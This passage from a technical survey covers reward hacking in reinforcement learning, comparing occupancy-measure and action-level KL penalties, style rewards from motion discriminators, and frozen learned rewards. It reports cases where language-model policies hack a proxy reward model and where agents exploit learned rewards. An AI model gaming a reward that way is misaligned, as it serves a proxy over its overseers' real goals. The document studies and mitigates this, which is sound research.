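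In their definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. This is narrower than exploitation in general. A policy that doubles its proxy reward and leaves the true reward unchanged has exploited the proxy but does not count as reward hacking.

Their main theorem bounds the true improvement from below. Let J be a policy's average reward, weighted by its occupancy measure, and σ a reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. Then

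(J_true(π) − J_true(ref)) / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · [ (J_proxy(π) − J_proxy(ref)) / σ_proxy − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

The left side is the improvement in true reward, in standard deviations. The first term in the brackets is the improvement in proxy reward on the same scale, and the second is a deduction for the part of that improvement that might be spurious. The deduction contains the χ² divergence between the two occupancy measures, which is the average of u − 1 over the policy's behavior, where u is the density ratio.

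The proof splits the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder with variance 1 − r². A policy can raise the average of that remainder only by changing which states and actions it visits, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits the increase to √(1 − r²) · √χ². For example, if r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25, the deduction is 0.3. A proxy improvement of 0.4 standard deviations then guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.125, but a proxy improvement of 0.3 doesn't guarantee any true improvement.

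Multiplying through by σ_proxy and dropping constants gives the objective

J_proxy(π) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy · √(1 − r²)

A proxy that is perfectly correlated with the true reward needs no penalty, and a nearly uncorrelated one needs a coefficient of almost a full standard deviation. The square root matters close to the reference policy, where √χ² grows in proportion to the size of a change, whereas the KL divergence grows with its square. With a KL penalty, there is therefore always some small step that raises the proxy by more than the penalty, even if it lowers the true reward. With the square-root penalty, the best policy can be the reference itself.

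The guarantee doesn't cover policies that visit states the reference never visits. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues also construct problems in which a policy could improve both rewards but the lower bound never rises above zero. A designer also needs to know the true reward to know r.

### Why an action penalty can't give the same guarantee

A companion theorem shows that action penalties have no similar guarantee. It applies to any f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over the states the policy visits and scaled by any increasing function. For each such penalty and each r, there is an environment where some policy improves the penalized proxy objective but earns less true reward than the reference.

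The proof uses an environment with four states. Two of them are there only to set the correlation. The other two are a good state with a low proxy reward and a bad state with a high one. In the good state, the policy chooses at each step whether to stay or move permanently to the bad state.

With γ = 0.99, the reference moves from the good state to the bad one 1 percent of the time, and its discounted time is split equally between them. A policy that moves 2 percent of the time spends only 33 percent of its discounted time in the good state, which raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The KL divergence between the two policies' action distributions is 0.004 in the good state and zero in the bad one, or 0.0013 on average when weighted by the time the second policy spends in each. The KL divergence between their occupancy measures is 0.058, about 44 times as large. As γ approaches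 1, the action divergence shrinks to zero, but the shift toward the bad state stays about the same size.

The theorem shows that for any fixed penalty, there is an environment with a long enough horizon to make it fail. An engineer who knows the horizon could multiply the KL coefficient by 1/(1 − γ), which by the earlier bound makes the action penalty at least as large as the occupancy penalty. But this would penalize harmless variations in the actions as much as changes that lead to dangerous states.

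### Estimating the penalty with a discriminator

Laidlaw and colleagues call their discriminator-based algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. Each round has five steps.

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect trajectories from both.
2. Train the discriminator to tell them apart. Its ideal output is log u.
3. Estimate χ² as the average of u − 1 over the current policy's behavior.
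4. Subtract (λ / √χ²) · (u − 1) from the proxy reward at each step.
5. Update the policy on the new rewards.

A KL version subtracts λ · log u instead. This gives the log-odds style reward derived earlier, with a reference policy's behavior in place of motion clips.

The χ² version exponentiates the discriminator's output, so a small error can become a huge penalty. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues limit the size of the discriminator term and drop the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when they estimate χ². Without the limit, training crashed with numerical errors, but making the limit ten times larger or smaller changed the results little. The limit also gives the penalty a maximum in practice, like AMP's, although the penalty in the theorem has none.

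### What the experiments found

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five environments. Besides traffic control, these were:

- **Pandemic mitigation:** the policy sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose monitoring:** the policy doses insulin, and the proxy puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- **A language model:** the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a much larger one with 8 billion stands in for the true reward.
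- **A gridworld:** a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looks watered.

The reference policies imitated a standard driving model for traffic, a tuned insulin controller for glucose, and a mix of hand-written and real government strategies for the pandemic. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, at the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better.

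| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action χ² | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
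| State χ² | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action χ² | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The strongest support for occupancy penalties comes from glucose monitoring. None of the 21 action-penalty settings beat the reference policy, while the best state-action χ² penalty closed 86 percent of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, action penalties also at best matched the reference.

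In traffic control, however, the state-only χ² penalty barely improved on the reference and did worse than both action penalties. The state-only KL penalty had a good median, but its standard deviation across seeds was 22.6, so at least one run must have gone badly wrong. The best pandemic result came from KL, not χ², and was still far below the result of training on the true reward. In the gridworld, state-action χ² beat training on the true reward, so the true-reward results in the last row aren't a reliable upper limit.

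The language-model column compares only χ² with KL, because action and occupancy penalties coincide there. The medians differ by 0.13, less than KL's standard deviation of 0.27. The difference in reliability is clearer. In a separate test, where GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' responses with the reference model's, the χ² runs won 52 to 54 percent of the time. The KL runs ranged from 12 to 54 percent because one of the five had learned to hack the reward. The χ² penalty also beat the reference at five of the nine coefficients tested, while the KL penalty did so at only two.

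This may be because the χ² penalty restricts small changes less than KL does, and large changes more. At its best coefficient, the χ² penalty is 0.0004 for a response that is twice as likely as under the reference, and the KL penalty is 0.005. For a response that is 1,000 times as likely, the χ² penalty is 0.80 and the KL penalty is only 0.15.

### Replications and objections

The table shows what each penalty can achieve with a well-chosen coefficient, but the coefficients were chosen using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) point out in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* that nobody can do this in practice. In traffic, glucose and the gridworld, the best state-action χ² coefficient was 0.2 · σ_proxy, the value the theorem's formula gives for a correlation of about 0.98.

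Liu and colleagues also question whether ORPO's discriminator learned anything. In the original code, its loss in traffic control stayed near 1.4, about what random guessing gives (2 log 2, or 1.39). A flat loss isn't conclusive, because even a perfect discriminator would have a loss of 1.39 if the policy behaved just like the reference. But when Liu and colleagues trained the discriminator much longer in each round, its loss fell below 0.2. Some of that drop could be memorization, since they made 200 passes over each batch. Laidlaw and colleagues had checked their discriminator in the glucose environment and found that its output tracked the true log-ratio well.

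Better training did not reliably improve the policies. Liu and colleagues reran ORPO with both training schedules, using their own reference policies.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO, original discriminator training | ORPO, longer discriminator training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −799 |
| Pandemic | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.06 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.3 |
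| Gridworld | 5.96 | 9.10 | 7.96 |

In the pandemic simulator, the original version fell below the reference, so it counts as reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' own definition. Longer training fixed that and slightly improved the glucose result, but it made the other two results worse. In the gridworld, Liu and colleagues' ORPO runs earned less than 1 at coefficients between 0.021 and 0.050, whereas the original paper by Laidlaw and colleagues reported 8.61 at 0.025 and 7.99 at 0.05.

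Their own method optimizes the policy for the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. Its objective again contains a χ² occupancy penalty, with a correction for the proxy reward the policy earns. It does far better than ORPO on worst-case reward, which it optimizes directly. On the actual true reward, it does better than the original ORPO in the pandemic and glucose environments and worse in the other three.

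A more basic objection is that a useful policy may have to go far from the reference. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) compares three policies in each of four gridworlds: a safe reference, one that hacks the proxy and one trained on the true reward. The comparison tests whether any penalty weight would rank the third policy above the other two. Suppose the reference has a proxy reward of 0, the hacking policy has 50 at a distance of 4, and the third policy has 10 at a distance of 2. The weight would have to be above 20 for the third policy to outrank the hacking policy and below 5 for it to outrank the reference, which is impossible.

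In tests with randomized versions of the policies, a suitable weight existed for all ten seeds in one gridworld and for none in the other three. With nearly deterministic versions, χ² had a suitable weight in 60, 40, 30 and 0 percent of seeds across the four gridworlds, and KL in 40, 50, 0 and 0 percent. The test ranks only these three policies, so training might find a fourth policy that improves on the reference without hacking. But the test shows that comparing visited states doesn't help much when the best behavior is unfamiliar.

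### What each penalty needs

A KL penalty needs a reference policy with known action probabilities. Language models have such a policy, but motion clips don't come with one. One could first train a policy to imitate the clips and use it as the reference, as Laidlaw and colleagues did with recorded driving and insulin doses. The penalty would then pull the new policy toward the imitation, including its mistakes.

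A discriminator can use the clips directly, but its density ratio is only an estimate. AMP's discriminator takes pairs of consecutive states as input, without actions, so the closest comparison in the results table is the state-only rows. The state-only penalties beat the action penalties in three of the four environments and did worse in traffic control. The comparison is imperfect because a pair of consecutive states also reveals something about the action between them.

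Language-model training and AMP also start from different policies. Language-model training begins at the reference policy, where every density ratio is 1, and the penalty discourages the policy from moving away. AMP normally begins with an untrained policy whose early motions barely overlap with the data. A discriminator can therefore separate the two almost perfectly, and its score has to guide the policy toward the data before it can keep the policy there. Laidlaw and colleagues started from the reference policy in the traffic, glucose and pandemic environments, so their evidence for occupancy penalties comes mostly from conditions closer to language-model training than to AMP.

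### Language models that act over many turns

Laidlaw and colleagues expected action and occupancy penalties to differ once language models hold long conversations or use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the full transcript, the two KL divergences remain equal even when users reply unpredictably, because the probabilities of the replies cancel and each transcript contains every earlier action.

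Matching visited states differs from matching actions when the state is something outside the transcript, such as the files on a computer. An agent that phrases its commands oddly but leaves the files as the reference policy would incurs a KL penalty but no occupancy penalty. If the agent deletes an important folder with one short command, the KL penalty applies only to the tokens of that command, while an occupancy penalty on the files would continue for as long as the folder was missing.

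Recent work confirms that multi-turn training needs some form of regularization. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a model in conversations with a simulated user, and a reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far. The policy still exploited the reward model, partly with the same tricks as in single-turn training, such as asking several questions at once. Because an agent's early decisions affect its later turns, *EPO* (2025) rewards randomness in the agent's choices, averaged over all turns of a trajectory. This reward is still a term on action probabilities, and it involves no reference policy. Neither experiment compares an action penalty with an occupancy penalty, so neither tests the prediction that the two will diverge for language-model agents.

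## When does a style reward guide learning, and when does it cost task performance?

A style reward helps a policy learn when the task reward alone gives it little direction and the reference data contain the motions the task needs. When the data lack those motions, or contain them in the wrong proportions, the style reward lowers task performance. How much it does so depends on its weight relative to the task reward. Engineers have mostly set that weight by hand, but some newer methods adjust it during training or let users change it afterwards.

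### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

*Reward shaping* means adding a term to the reward to make a task easier to learn, but a badly chosen term can change what the policy learns to do. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng et al. (1999) recount a case in which an agent riding a simulated bicycle received a bonus for moving toward its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

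Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the kind of term that avoids this. It starts from a *potential* Φ, a function that says how promising each state is, and rewards the change in potential from one state to the next:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

When these terms are discounted and summed over a long run, everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy doesn't change. If episodes can end, the final state needs a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping term of any other form changes the best policy in some environment.

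Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial value estimates already include the potential function Φ.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compares two kinds of reward shaping on humanoid walking. Direct shaping adds the current value of Φ to the reward at every step, while potential-based shaping rewards only improvement in Φ. AMP's style reward is a form of direct shaping. With γ = 0.99, a policy that matches the data receives 0.75 per step, for a discounted total of 75, while a policy whose motion is unlike anything in the data receives 0. That difference can easily change which policy is best.

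A style reward is meant to change which policy is optimal. Suppose rattling its feet is the best way for a simulated robot to reach a commanded speed. A potential-based term may help the robot learn to rattle sooner, but it can't make walking the better choice, as a style reward can. A style reward may also help the policy explore, but only as a side effect and with no guarantee about the final policy.

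### Demonstrations as a guide to exploration

The exploration benefit matters most when the task reward is *sparse*, for example when it is zero until the task succeeds. A policy that starts out acting at random may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, addressed this by also rewarding the policy for matching the occupancy measure of demonstrations, so that it can improve before its first success. They reported state-of-the-art results on sparse-reward benchmarks, even with few and imperfect demonstrations.

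Kang and colleagues call the effect "implicit dynamic reward shaping", dynamic because the added reward depends on how the current policy differs from the demonstrations and so changes as the policy learns. It is not shaping in Ng and colleagues' sense, because as long as the term stays in the objective at a fixed weight, imperfect demonstrations that guide the policy early in training can also limit its final performance.

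Style rewards can help robots in a similar way. In *DAMP*, a humanoid trains on terrain that gets harder as it succeeds, so the average difficulty level it reaches measures task performance. Removing the style reward lowered that level from 5.76 to 4.74 on stairs, from 5.84 to 4.89 on slopes and from 5.89 to 4.32 on rough ground. *DAMP* also reports faster learning with the style reward, but gives no figures. An earlier system with the same kind of style reward reached only 4.33 to 4.65, about as low as DAMP without one, so the style reward helped only in combination with the rest of the design.

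A style reward can also be a poor guide. Peng and colleagues trained a character to copy a front flip using only the style reward. It learned to shuffle forward without falling instead, and its average pose error was 0.425 meters, compared with 0.278 for a method that tracks the recording frame by frame. Peng and colleagues also start training episodes from poses in the clips, so the character experiences the middle of a movement before it can get there by itself. Part of AMP's exploration benefit may come from these starting poses rather than from the discriminator.

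### When the data lack what the task needs

The clearest evidence that a style reward can hurt task performance comes from Peng and colleagues' Target Heading task, in which a humanoid must move in a given direction at a given speed. They trained the humanoid with the same weights but different sets of clips, and scored task performance from 0 to 1.

| Reference data | Length of clips (seconds) | Target speed (m/s) | Task return |
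|---|---|---|---|
| Varied locomotion | 434 | 1 to 5 | 0.90 |
| Walking only | 230 | 1 to 5 | 0.46 |
| Running only | 204 | 1 to 5 | 0.63 |
| Stealthy walk | 137 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Zombie walk | 18 | 1 | 0.94 |

With varied data, the character walks at about 1 m/s, jogs at about 2.5 m/s and runs at about 4.5 m/s. With only walking data, it never runs and so can't reach the higher speeds, and with only running data, it can't match the lower ones. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference. A single 18-second zombie clip was enough for a return of 0.94 because that character only had to move at 1 m/s.

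The data therefore limit performance only for a given task weight. AMP caps how much reward the character can lose by departing from the data, so a large enough task weight should eventually make a character trained only on walking data run. It would then have no examples of how to run naturally.

The limit on task performance also depends more on the kinds of movement in the reference clips than on their exact speeds. Escontrela and colleagues trained a robot with clips of a dog pacing, trotting, cantering and turning, and it followed commanded speeds that were not in the clips. Its average speed was only 4 to 10 percent below the command. Peng and colleagues' character learned a useful movement that was not in its data, tucking into a roll when it fell forward so that it could get up sooner.

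A style reward can also hurt task performance when the dataset includes useful motions but they are rare. Mo and colleagues kept every clip in a locomotion dataset but repeated the walking clips 2, 5, 20 or 100 times, then trained AMP to reach target locations. Its return fell from 408 without repetition to 395, 382, 361 and 361, respectively. Repeating the walking clips made running rare in the data, and a discriminator penalizes behavior that is more common in the policy than in the data. Adding many walking clips because they are easy to record can therefore make a character worse at tasks that require speed.

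### Why style weights are hard to compare

Reward weights from different projects can't be compared directly, because each project defines its own task reward, and multiplying that reward by 10 has the same effect on the trade-off as dividing the style weight by 10. Escontrela and colleagues' weights of 0.35 for the task and 0.65 for style therefore don't necessarily put more emphasis on style than Peng and colleagues' equal weights.

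In *Constrained Style Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Task Optimality* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2025), the reward terms for following the commanded velocity total at most 1.5 per step for the four-legged robot and 8 for the humanoid. An AMP style reward lies between 0 and 1 for both, so the same style weight would count for far more relative to the task reward on the four-legged robot.

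Even the maximum reward is only a rough guide, because training responds to differences in reward between behaviors. In Escontrela and colleagues' work, the velocity term falls exponentially with the error. A robot that is 0.08 m/s off the commanded velocity still receives about 92 percent of the term, so a modest gain in style reward can offset the loss. If the term fell to zero at that error, the same weights would produce a robot that tracks the commanded velocity much more accurately.

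The effect of a style reward also depends on its formula. *DAMP* trains a discriminator with targets of +½ for the data and −½ for the policy, and its published style reward is max(0, 1 − D/4). As written, this formula gives 0.875 for motion that looks recorded and 1.125 for motion that looks like the policy's own, the opposite of what a style reward should do. It is probably a misprint of AMP's squared formula, but readers can't tell from the text how strong the style term was, even if they know its weight.

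A more useful report would give the spread of each reward during training along with its weight, or show results at several weights.

### Separate critics and adjustable weights

One response is to put the rewards on a common scale automatically. Policy training usually relies on a *critic*, a network that predicts the return from each state. An action's *advantage* is the return that followed it minus the critic's prediction, and training makes actions with positive advantages more likely. With a single critic for the summed reward, the reward term that varies most dominates the advantages.

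In *Composite Motion Learning with Task Control*, Xu, Shang and colleagues (2023) instead give each objective its own critic and normalize its advantages before combining them. If the task advantages typically varied by 10 and the style advantages by 1, the style reward would have little influence on the update in a plain sum. After normalization, both have the same influence, and the policy improves on both at a similar pace.

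Their system also uses several discriminators, each for a different part of the body. The character can learn leg motion from clips of walking and arm motion from clips of aiming a weapon, even if no clip shows an actor doing both. This makes the character less limited by the available clips when it must perform skills at the same time, which Peng and colleagues had listed as a weakness of AMP.

Xu and colleagues present the method as a way to avoid choosing weights. *AMOR* objects that it still produces only one trade-off, with fixed weights for all the body groups. Normalization also changes how much the style reward counts during training. If the spread of the style advantages shrinks from 1 to 0.1 as the motion improves, dividing by that spread makes each unit of style reward count ten times as much. The policy is then no longer maximizing a fixed weighted sum, so there is no fixed equivalent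 β like the one calculated earlier for AMP.

AMOR, presented in 2025, lets users choose the reward weights after training. It has seven objectives, six for following different aspects of a reference motion and one for smoothness. At the start of each training episode, AMOR draws random weights that add up to 1 and gives them to the policy as an extra input. The critic predicts a separate return for each objective. After training, a user can run the same policy with any combination of weights and change them while the robot moves.

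Alegre and colleagues used this to make a two-legged robot perform a double pirouette. They needed a high weight on velocity at the start, to build up enough spin, and a high weight on smoothness at the end. Finding the weights took about a day of experiments on the robot. Training the policy takes about five days, so retraining for every new set of weights would have been impractical. However, an ordinary policy trained for one fixed set of weights learned faster.

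AMOR trains its main policy on seven objectives, none of which is a learned style reward. It uses a discriminator only in a later stage, to reward a second policy that picks the objectives' weights from moment to moment. Picking the weights this way reduced the average joint error from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees compared with equal weights. When Alegre and colleagues trained the main policy directly on the discriminator's score, the policy collapsed to a narrow range of behavior.

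Extending the idea to a task–style weight would raise a further difficulty, because a co-trained discriminator learns from the policy's behavior, which would vary with the weight. Unless the discriminator also received the weight as an input, the style reward at one weight would depend on how the policy moves at all the others.

### ConsMimic: as much style as the task allows

Wen and colleagues' method, ConsMimic, replaces the weight with a limit on how much task performance the designer is willing to lose. It looks for the policy with the highest style value among those that keep at least a fraction α of the best possible task value:

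maximize v_style(π) subject to v_task(π) ≥ α · v*

Here v_style and v_task are expected returns, and v* is the best achievable task return. The standard way to solve such a problem is to introduce a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a weight that training adjusts until the policy meets the constraint. The objective becomes

v_style(π) + λ · ( v_task(π) − α · v* )

Since nobody knows v* in advance, ConsMimic estimates it. Training runs as follows.

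1. **Warm-up.** Train on the task reward alone until performance levels off, and use the average task return as the first estimate of v*.
2. **Separate advantages.** Run the policy, compute the task and style advantages with separate critics, and normalize each.
3. **Policy update.** Combine the two as σ(λ) · A_task + (1 − σ(λ)) · A_style and update the policy. The sigmoid function σ turns λ into a share between 0 and 1.
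4. **Multiplier update.** Raise λ if the task return is below α · v*, and lower it if the return is above.
5. **New estimate.** From time to time, raise v* if the policy has beaten it. The estimate never goes down.

For example, suppose the warm-up policy's task return is 100 and α is 0.9, so the threshold is 90. If the return drops to 85 after the style reward is added, λ rises and the task reward gets a larger share of the update. If it is 95 instead, λ falls and the style reward gets a larger share. If the return later reaches 104, the threshold rises to 93.6.

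Wen and colleagues tested the method on three robots, each with demonstrations that fit the task imperfectly. They compared it with fixed style shares of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, using five random seeds.

- **Arm (α = 0.9).** The arm had to reach a target efficiently, but the demonstrations took a wavy path. ConsMimic earned a task reward of 0.78 and imitated the path much better than the task-only policy. In a separate test, α = 1 made the arm ignore the demonstration, 0.9 gave a compromise, and 0.8 let the arm follow the demonstration fully.
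- **Quadruped (α = 0.7).** The robot had to walk forward in one task and sideways in another, with demonstrations that mostly showed forward trotting. On the sideways task, ConsMimic stayed close to the task-only policy's performance and imitated the trot better than the fixed-weight policies.
- **Humanoid (α = 0.9).** The robot had to cross flat ground, stairs and stepping stones, but all its demonstrations came from flat ground. A fixed share of 0.5 gave good imitation but failed on the stairs and stones. A share of 0 kept task performance but imitated less well.

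Across all six tasks, only the fixed share of 0.5 imitated the demonstrations better than ConsMimic, and when it did, it performed the task worse. But the comparison included only three fixed shares, and a share of 0.3, or a different share for each robot, might have come closer. The stronger argument for ConsMimic is that a designer can decide to give up at most 10 percent of task performance without knowing which weight will achieve that.

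On the real quadruped, ConsMimic used 14.5 percent less mechanical energy than the task-only policy, 1,143 joules per run compared with 1,337. The standard deviations were 450 and 515, so the difference is uncertain. Its feet also stayed in the air longer, 0.37 seconds per step compared with 0.28. The hardware test didn't include a fixed-weight policy, so it is stronger evidence for the style reward than for the constraint.

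Setting the constraint as a fraction of the best return solves the scale problem, because multiplying the task reward by a constant doesn't change which policies meet it. But adding a constant to the reward changes how strict the constraint is. If a bonus at every step raises all returns by 100, the best return in the example becomes 200, and the 90 percent threshold allows a loss of 20 instead of 10. If penalties make the best return negative, no policy can meet the constraint, because 90 percent of −10 is −9, which is higher than the best return.

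The warm-up also loses the exploration benefit of the style reward. On a sparse task that a policy can't learn without demonstrations, the warm-up would end with a low v*, so the constraint would at first be easy to satisfy. Raising v* later can correct this only if the policy finds a better solution while it is mostly optimizing the style reward.

### Limiting task loss or limiting distance

The adaptive KL penalty of Ziegler and colleagues, which adjusts β to reach a target divergence, uses the same kind of feedback for the opposite purpose. With KL as the divergence measured on the latest batch, the update is

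e = (KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

β ← β · (1 + 0.1e)

With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 11, e is 0.1 and β rises by 1 percent. At 30 nats, e is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2 percent per update, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. If the divergence is below the target, β falls and the policy moves further from the reference policy.

ConsMimic and a KL penalty with a target both use a weighted sum of a task term and a closeness term, and both adjust the weight automatically. ConsMimic adjusts it to limit the loss of task performance, so the policy can move as far from the demonstrations as the task requires. The KL penalty adjusts it to keep the policy at a set distance from the reference, whatever task reward the policy can get there.

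The choice between a minimum task reward and a limit on distance from the reference depends on how much the designer trusts the task reward. Wen and colleagues' task rewards already include penalties for torque, jerky actions, slipping feet and tilting, so a policy that scores well on them probably moves acceptably. With a reward for velocity alone, the warm-up could converge on the rattling gait, and ConsMimic would then require 90 percent of a score that came from exploiting the simulator. A language model's reward usually comes from another learned model, which becomes less reliable as the text moves further from its training data. A limit on distance makes more sense there, because a high reward far from the reference may be meaningless.

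Both methods can go all the way to their limits even when stopping earlier would be safer. ConsMimic lets task performance fall to the threshold as long as style improves. The KL controller lowers β until the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy reaches 10 nats, even if the last few nats add only spurious reward.

### Adapting the prior to the situation

A single weight on the style reward applies in every situation the robot meets, even if training adjusts it. But demonstrations from flat ground may be a poor guide on stairs, even if they help on flat ground. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't separate the helpful features of a demonstration from the harmful ones.

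Some work from 2026 varies the influence of the data with the situation. The simplest approach is to switch the style reward off in some situations, as Wu and colleagues do with AMP for running and jumping. *DAMP* mentions "dynamic reward interpolation" between task and style, but its published reward has two coefficients that appear constant and no schedule for changing them.

Mo and colleagues change how much each reference motion counts instead of changing the weight. Their method, Context-Aware Motion Priors (CMP), trains one network to encode the situation, such as a target's direction and distance, and another to encode a motion. The motion's relevance is the similarity between the two codes. Training raises this similarity for motions that worked better than expected in that situation, and a second loss keeps the codes close to the recorded data. CMP then counts each reference motion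 in proportion to its relevance when training an add-on to the discriminator, which also receives the situation as an input.

AMP penalizes natural running when the commands call for it more often than it occurs in the data. CMP can remove this penalty by giving the running clips nearly all the weight whenever the command is to run, so that the discriminator compares the policy's running with running from the data.

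The table shows task returns for AMP with and without CMP, and how much experience each needed to reach 80 percent of AMP's final return.

| Task | Return, AMP | Return, with CMP | Steps needed, AMP (millions) | Steps needed, with CMP (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a location | 408 | 467 | 650 | 240 |
| Move one way, face another | 299 | 480 | 120 | 120 |
| Follow a path | 184 | 302 | 680 | 270 |
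| Dodge a ball | 424 | 458 | 760 | 560 |
| Dribble a ball | 319 | 456 | 520 | 280 |

CMP was also much less sensitive to repeated walking clips. With 100 copies of each, its return fell by 2.8 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for AMP. The learned relevance also fit the task, favoring walking clips for nearby targets and fast running clips for distant ones. Gains were smaller when Mo and colleagues applied CMP to a score-matching prior, where the style reward comes from a fixed model instead of a discriminator trained alongside the policy.

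CMP can't supply a motion that the data lack, so it would not help the walking-only character run. It is also unclear how much of its improvement comes from better-chosen references. Giving every clip the same weight should make the mismatch worse, since the discriminator would then compare each situation with the whole dataset, yet this version still beat AMP at dribbling. Shuffling the relevance scores slowed learning but left the final dribbling return competitive. Mo and colleagues did not measure motion quality directly, so the published returns can't rule out that some of the extra task return comes from a style reward that restricts the policy less.

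## What happens when the discriminator stops learning?

A policy trained against a frozen discriminator usually learns to score well without moving naturally. In the most direct test, freezing AMP's discriminator cut average style accuracy from 96 percent to 21 percent, while task performance fell by only 12 percent. A frozen style reward can still work if something else limits what the policy can do, or if the frozen network models the recordings instead of the difference between the recordings and one policy's behavior.

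A frozen discriminator would be useful because it could serve many policies, as a reference policy does in language-model training. A co-trained discriminator is trained with one policy, so every new policy needs a new discriminator and continued access to the motion clips.

### What a frozen score measures

An ideal discriminator estimates the density ratio between the data and the policy it trains against. Let p be the distribution of motions in the data and q_old that policy's distribution. After freezing, the score still reflects p / q_old, whatever the new policy does. With the log-odds reward, a new policy with distribution q therefore earns, on average,

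E_q[ log(p / q_old) ] = −KL(q ‖ p) + KL(q ‖ q_old)

The first term is the usual penalty for leaving the data, but the second rewards the new policy for differing from the old one. The frozen discriminator therefore provides less useful training signal the more closely the old policy matched the data. If the match was perfect, the two terms cancel, and every mix of recorded motions earns the same reward.

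Freezing the discriminator also removes the feedback that keeps a policy balanced between motions. In the earlier example, the data was 90 percent walking and 10 percent running, and a bonus of 0.3 for running led AMP's policy to run about 25 percent of the time. If the discriminator stops learning at that point, running earns a style reward of 0.49 and walking 0.79, however often the policy does either. A new policy trained against this frozen discriminator will always run if the bonus is 0.35 and always walk if it is 0.25. With a co-trained discriminator, a bonus of 0.35 would raise the share of running only to about 28 percent.

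These problems arise even if the discriminator perfectly scores every motion from the old policy and the recordings. The training loss doesn't constrain its scores for other motions, so those scores depend on how the network extrapolates. Errors in them can earn the policy reward because AMP's formula gives a positive reward for any score between −1 and +3.

A new policy starts with random behavior and passes through many unfamiliar motions, so it has many chances to find one that the network overrates. A co-trained discriminator would soon receive that motion as a negative example and lower its score. (Policies can exploit co-trained discriminators too, but they have to keep up with the updates.)

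### Earlier evidence from learned rewards

Christiano, Leike and colleagues encountered the same problem before AMP, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained a reward predictor on people's choices between pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior, and normally kept collecting choices as the agent learned. When they used only choices from early in training, the agent moved on to behavior that the predictor had not learned to judge, and it performed poorly. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies.

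Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, considered tasks where the designer can supply examples of success, such as images of the finished result. A simple approach is to train a classifier to recognize success and use its output as the reward. But they noted that it is unclear which failures to train the classifier on, and that the policy can learn to exploit the classifier. Their method, VICE, addresses both problems by using the current policy's behavior as the negative examples. It repeatedly runs the policy, retrains the classifier on the new samples and updates the policy.

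Retraining a discriminator takes much less human labor than retraining a predictor of human preferences. Christiano and colleagues needed a person to judge each new pair of clips, whereas everything the policy does can automatically serve as a negative example for a discriminator.

### Freezing AMP's discriminator

Mu, Zhang and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on frozen style rewards in *SMP* (December 2025, revised April 2026). They first trained a policy and a discriminator together with AMP. Then they froze the discriminator and used it to train a new policy on the *same* task, so a change of task can't explain any failure.

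The task was to reach a target location in one of 12 styles, such as walking like a zombie or with high knees. AMP had a discriminator for each style, and both rewards had a weight of 0.5. To measure style, Mu and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the 100STYLE dataset, which contains more than 20 hours of motion in 100 styles. They never used its output to reward the policies. The table shows six of the styles and the average over all 12, with task returns scaled from 0 to 1.

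| Style | Task return, co-trained | Task return, frozen | Style accuracy, co-trained | Style accuracy, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 0.867 | 0.871 | 0.981 | 0.000 |
| Hands between legs | 0.870 | 0.888 | 0.690 | 0.000 |
| High knees | 0.882 | 0.872 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| Crossover | 0.866 | 0.470 | 0.994 | 0.320 |
| Skip | 0.875 | 0.512 | 0.985 | 0.425 |
| Zombie | 0.872 | 0.823 | 0.973 | 0.649 |
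| Average of all 12 | 0.874 | 0.771 | 0.962 | 0.205 |

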